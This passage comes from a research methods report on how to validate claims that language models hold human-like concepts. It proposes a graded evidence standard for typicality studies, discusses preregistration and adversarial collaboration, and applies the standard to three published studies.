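Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning. Kearns would start from the models' scores, because people and models differ too much for a human theory to apply to models unchanged. Kearns cites an earlier study in which such a theory did not fit the scores of 591 models. Freiesleben could reply that the theory was still useful because it made a testable prediction, even though that prediction failed.

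Lin takes seriously the requirement that a construct exist in the model and cause the model's scores, while Freiesleben rejects it. Each position suits a different claim. A network of relations is enough to describe how a model judges typicality, but saying that an internal concept guides those judgements is a causal claim. Bean and colleagues take no side and offer a checklist that people with either view could use.

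### A graded standard

The standard below has four levels, which adapt Lin's principle to research on concepts:

- **Single-test claim:** this model's typicality ratings match people's on this test.
- **General behavioural claim:** this model judges typicality much as people do.
- **Internal-structure claim:** this model's internal activity arranges birds much as people's judgements do.
- **Concept claim:** this model has a human-like concept of birds that guides its answers in different tasks.

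An asterisk marks a requirement that is new in this report. The others come from published work on validity or on language models. The requirements in each column add to those in the columns to its left.

| | Single-test claim | General behavioural claim | Internal-structure claim | Concept claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One, fixed in advance and run twice | Ten or more wordings*, at least two tasks | Several surrounding sentences* | Several wordings in each of three tasks* |
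| Models | One dated version | Several families if the claim is about models in general | An open model, with the layer chosen on separate items* | The same open model in every task* |
| Items | Any set that the claim names | Representative items, scored within each category* | Enough items to rule out a chance match | Items not used to find the structure* |
| Human data | The same task, with a noise ceiling | New ratings for some items* | A human similarity structure, with a ceiling for each category* | People's agreement between the same tasks |
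| Altered tests | A check for memorised answers | New or altered items, which people also answer | Controls with shuffled ratings and an untrained model | A task not used to find the structure* |
| Replication | Published prompts and raw answers | A second team that writes its own prompts* | A second team that uses another model family* | A second team that repeats the intervention* |
| Interventions | None | None | None | A change to the structure that alters answers in at least two tasks* |

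Ten wordings is a compromise. If scores vary between prompts by 8 points, averaging over ten wordings reduces the error from wording to about 2.5 points. Running each prompt twice is worthwhile even at temperature zero, because Lin's workflow warns that answers from a company's servers can still vary. It also advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as describing only those models.

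The intervention needs two controls, a random change of the same size and a set of unrelated questions.

A claim that a model *lacks* something also needs evidence, at every level, that the test could have detected it. The model should be able to use the answer format, and the same measure should detect the ability in some other system. Memorised answers are less of a concern here because they would usually raise a score.

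### Committing to a test in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. It works less well for models than for people, because a researcher can secretly try a hundred prompts on an existing model and then register the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes testing the next model released, and reports how well this works in practice.

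The researchers chose two questions with known answers. One asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other asked whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for cases in which a set-up produced a false effect. In 73 to 74 percent of these cases, the same set-up did not produce the effect on the next model. When they preregistered the experiment, six of seven misleading set-ups did not produce a false effect on the next model.

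So roughly a quarter of the false effects remained, and a concept study would still need several prompts. The registration must also define which future models qualify, or the researcher could wait for one that gives the result they want. Lin suggests registering in two stages, first the plan for developing the prompts and then the main experiment with the finished prompts.

### When two studies disagree

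Heyman and Heyman found that GPT-3.5's typicality ratings correlated moderately with people's, while Shani and colleagues found little typicality in the internal activity of most of the models they tested. No published procedure exists for reconciling such studies of concepts, but the following four steps would work.*

1. **Align the claims.** Rewrite both as answers to one question, such as whether the model orders birds by typicality as people do. If this is impossible, the studies don't conflict. Here, one concerns answers and the other internal activity, so both could be right.
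2. **List the differences in design.** These two studies used different models, measures and human ratings. Shani and colleagues also seem to have pooled all the categories.
3. **Change one thing at a time,** using one open model. Start once from each study's design, because the effect of a change can depend on everything else.
4. **Run both complete designs on the same set of models,** to find out whether the explanation holds beyond the model from the third step.

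Suppose the third step gave these correlations with human ratings:

| | Each category separately | All categories together |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted rating | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Pooling the categories lowers the result by 0.10 with prompted ratings but by 0.20 with cosine similarity, so a researcher who started only from the ratings would underestimate the effect of pooling on the other study. Switching from ratings to cosine similarity lowers the result by 0.35 without pooling and 0.45 with it, so most of the disagreement comes from the measure. When two studies differ in six ways, changing one difference at a time from each study's setup takes 14 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 64.

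The procedure is more convincing if both sides carry it out together, because neither can then dismiss an unwelcome result by criticising a method it had approved. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study jointly and state beforehand which results would count against each side. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) cites examples going back to 2001, including one on loss aversion. For typicality, each side would predict the four numbers in the table before anyone ran the test.

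Part of this work could be automated. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents represent rival theories and propose experiments for which the theories predict different results. The system then estimates which experiment would be most informative and runs it. So far it has used simulated answers from three known models of how people learn categories, so researchers can check whether it selects the right theory.

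### The standard applied to three claims

The table applies the standard to three studies. The naming study by Xu and colleagues favours models, the study by Suresh and colleagues is unfavourable to them, and the study by Shani and colleagues is mixed.

| | Xu and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Models form human-like concepts that stay stable across contexts | Models' concepts do not cohere across tasks | Models capture categories but little typicality |
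| Level | Concept | Concept (negative) | Internal structure (partly negative) |
| Prompts | Partly met: many sets of examples, but one task | Partly met: three tasks, but little variation in wording | Partly met: eight sentences compared in eight models |
| Models | Met: one open model in depth, 66 others on naming | Partly met: three models | Met: more than 40 |
| Items | Met: 1,854 objects | Not met: 30 items in two categories | Partly met: 34 categories, apparently pooled |
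| Human data | Partly met: ratings, choices and brain activity, but no comparison between tasks | Met: people did the same three tasks | Partly met: ratings from the 1970s |
| Altered tests | Partly met: misleading labels and shuffled descriptions | Not met: no check that models could use the scale | Partly met: the measure found some typicality in Word2Vec |
| Replication | A follow-up, but none known by a second team | None known on a recent model | None known |
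| Interventions | Partly met: in the follow-up, within each task only | None | Not required |
| What the evidence supports | A partly human-like structure that the model uses in naming | GPT-3's answers cohered less than people's on these items | Human-like categories, but little typicality by one measure |

Each of the three studies supports a useful claim, but a narrower one than its researchers made. Xu and colleagues come closest to supporting a claim about concepts. They mainly lack evidence that changing the structure behind naming would also change the model's similarity ratings.

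Suresh and colleagues have the best human data for their claim, and they acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might give a different result. People's ratings were highly reliable even though, by their account, the scale people used had the same confusing labels as GPT-3's, such as "likely similar" for 5. This weakens the case that the labels caused GPT-3's poor pairwise ratings. The labels may still have confused GPT-3, but only a new test with plain labels could show this.

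The comparison with Word2Vec strengthens Shani and colleagues' negative result, because it shows that cosine similarity can detect some typicality in those older embeddings. But the same measure may still miss typicality in a model that stores it differently.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Collecting the evidence for a general behavioural claim takes little work. Asking about 100 items in ten wordings, with each question run twice, produces 2,000 short answers per model. If 30 people rate the same items at five seconds each, they need about four hours in total. Freiesleben points out that giving a model more tests is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs. Bean and colleagues add that a small, well-chosen set of items can be more valid than a large one.

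Interventions and second teams take far more resources, and few groups have enough for both. The standard requires an intervention only for a concept claim, where no less demanding evidence can replace it. For other gaps, researchers can follow Bean and colleagues, who let benchmark authors skip items on their checklist but ask them to explain each omission.

Another objection is that much of human psychology would fail these requirements. Some of it would, especially studies that use one wording and one group of students, but good psychological tests meet demanding standards. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, common benchmarks for reliability are 0.70 to 0.90, and a leading personality questionnaire reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. Rosch's typicality ratings would also do well, because results from other tasks and a later group of participants largely supported them.

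Human studies would still fail the requirement for interventions, since nobody can copy a concept's activity from one moment of a person's thinking into another. Psychologists can partly make up for this because people have similar brains and learn language in similar ways, so a test that works for several hundred people will probably work for others. A language model can give the same answers as a person through a very different process, so a test's success with people is weaker evidence that it works for a model.

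A team that tests one model with one prompt can publish a sound result if it claims only that this model gave these answers to this prompt.
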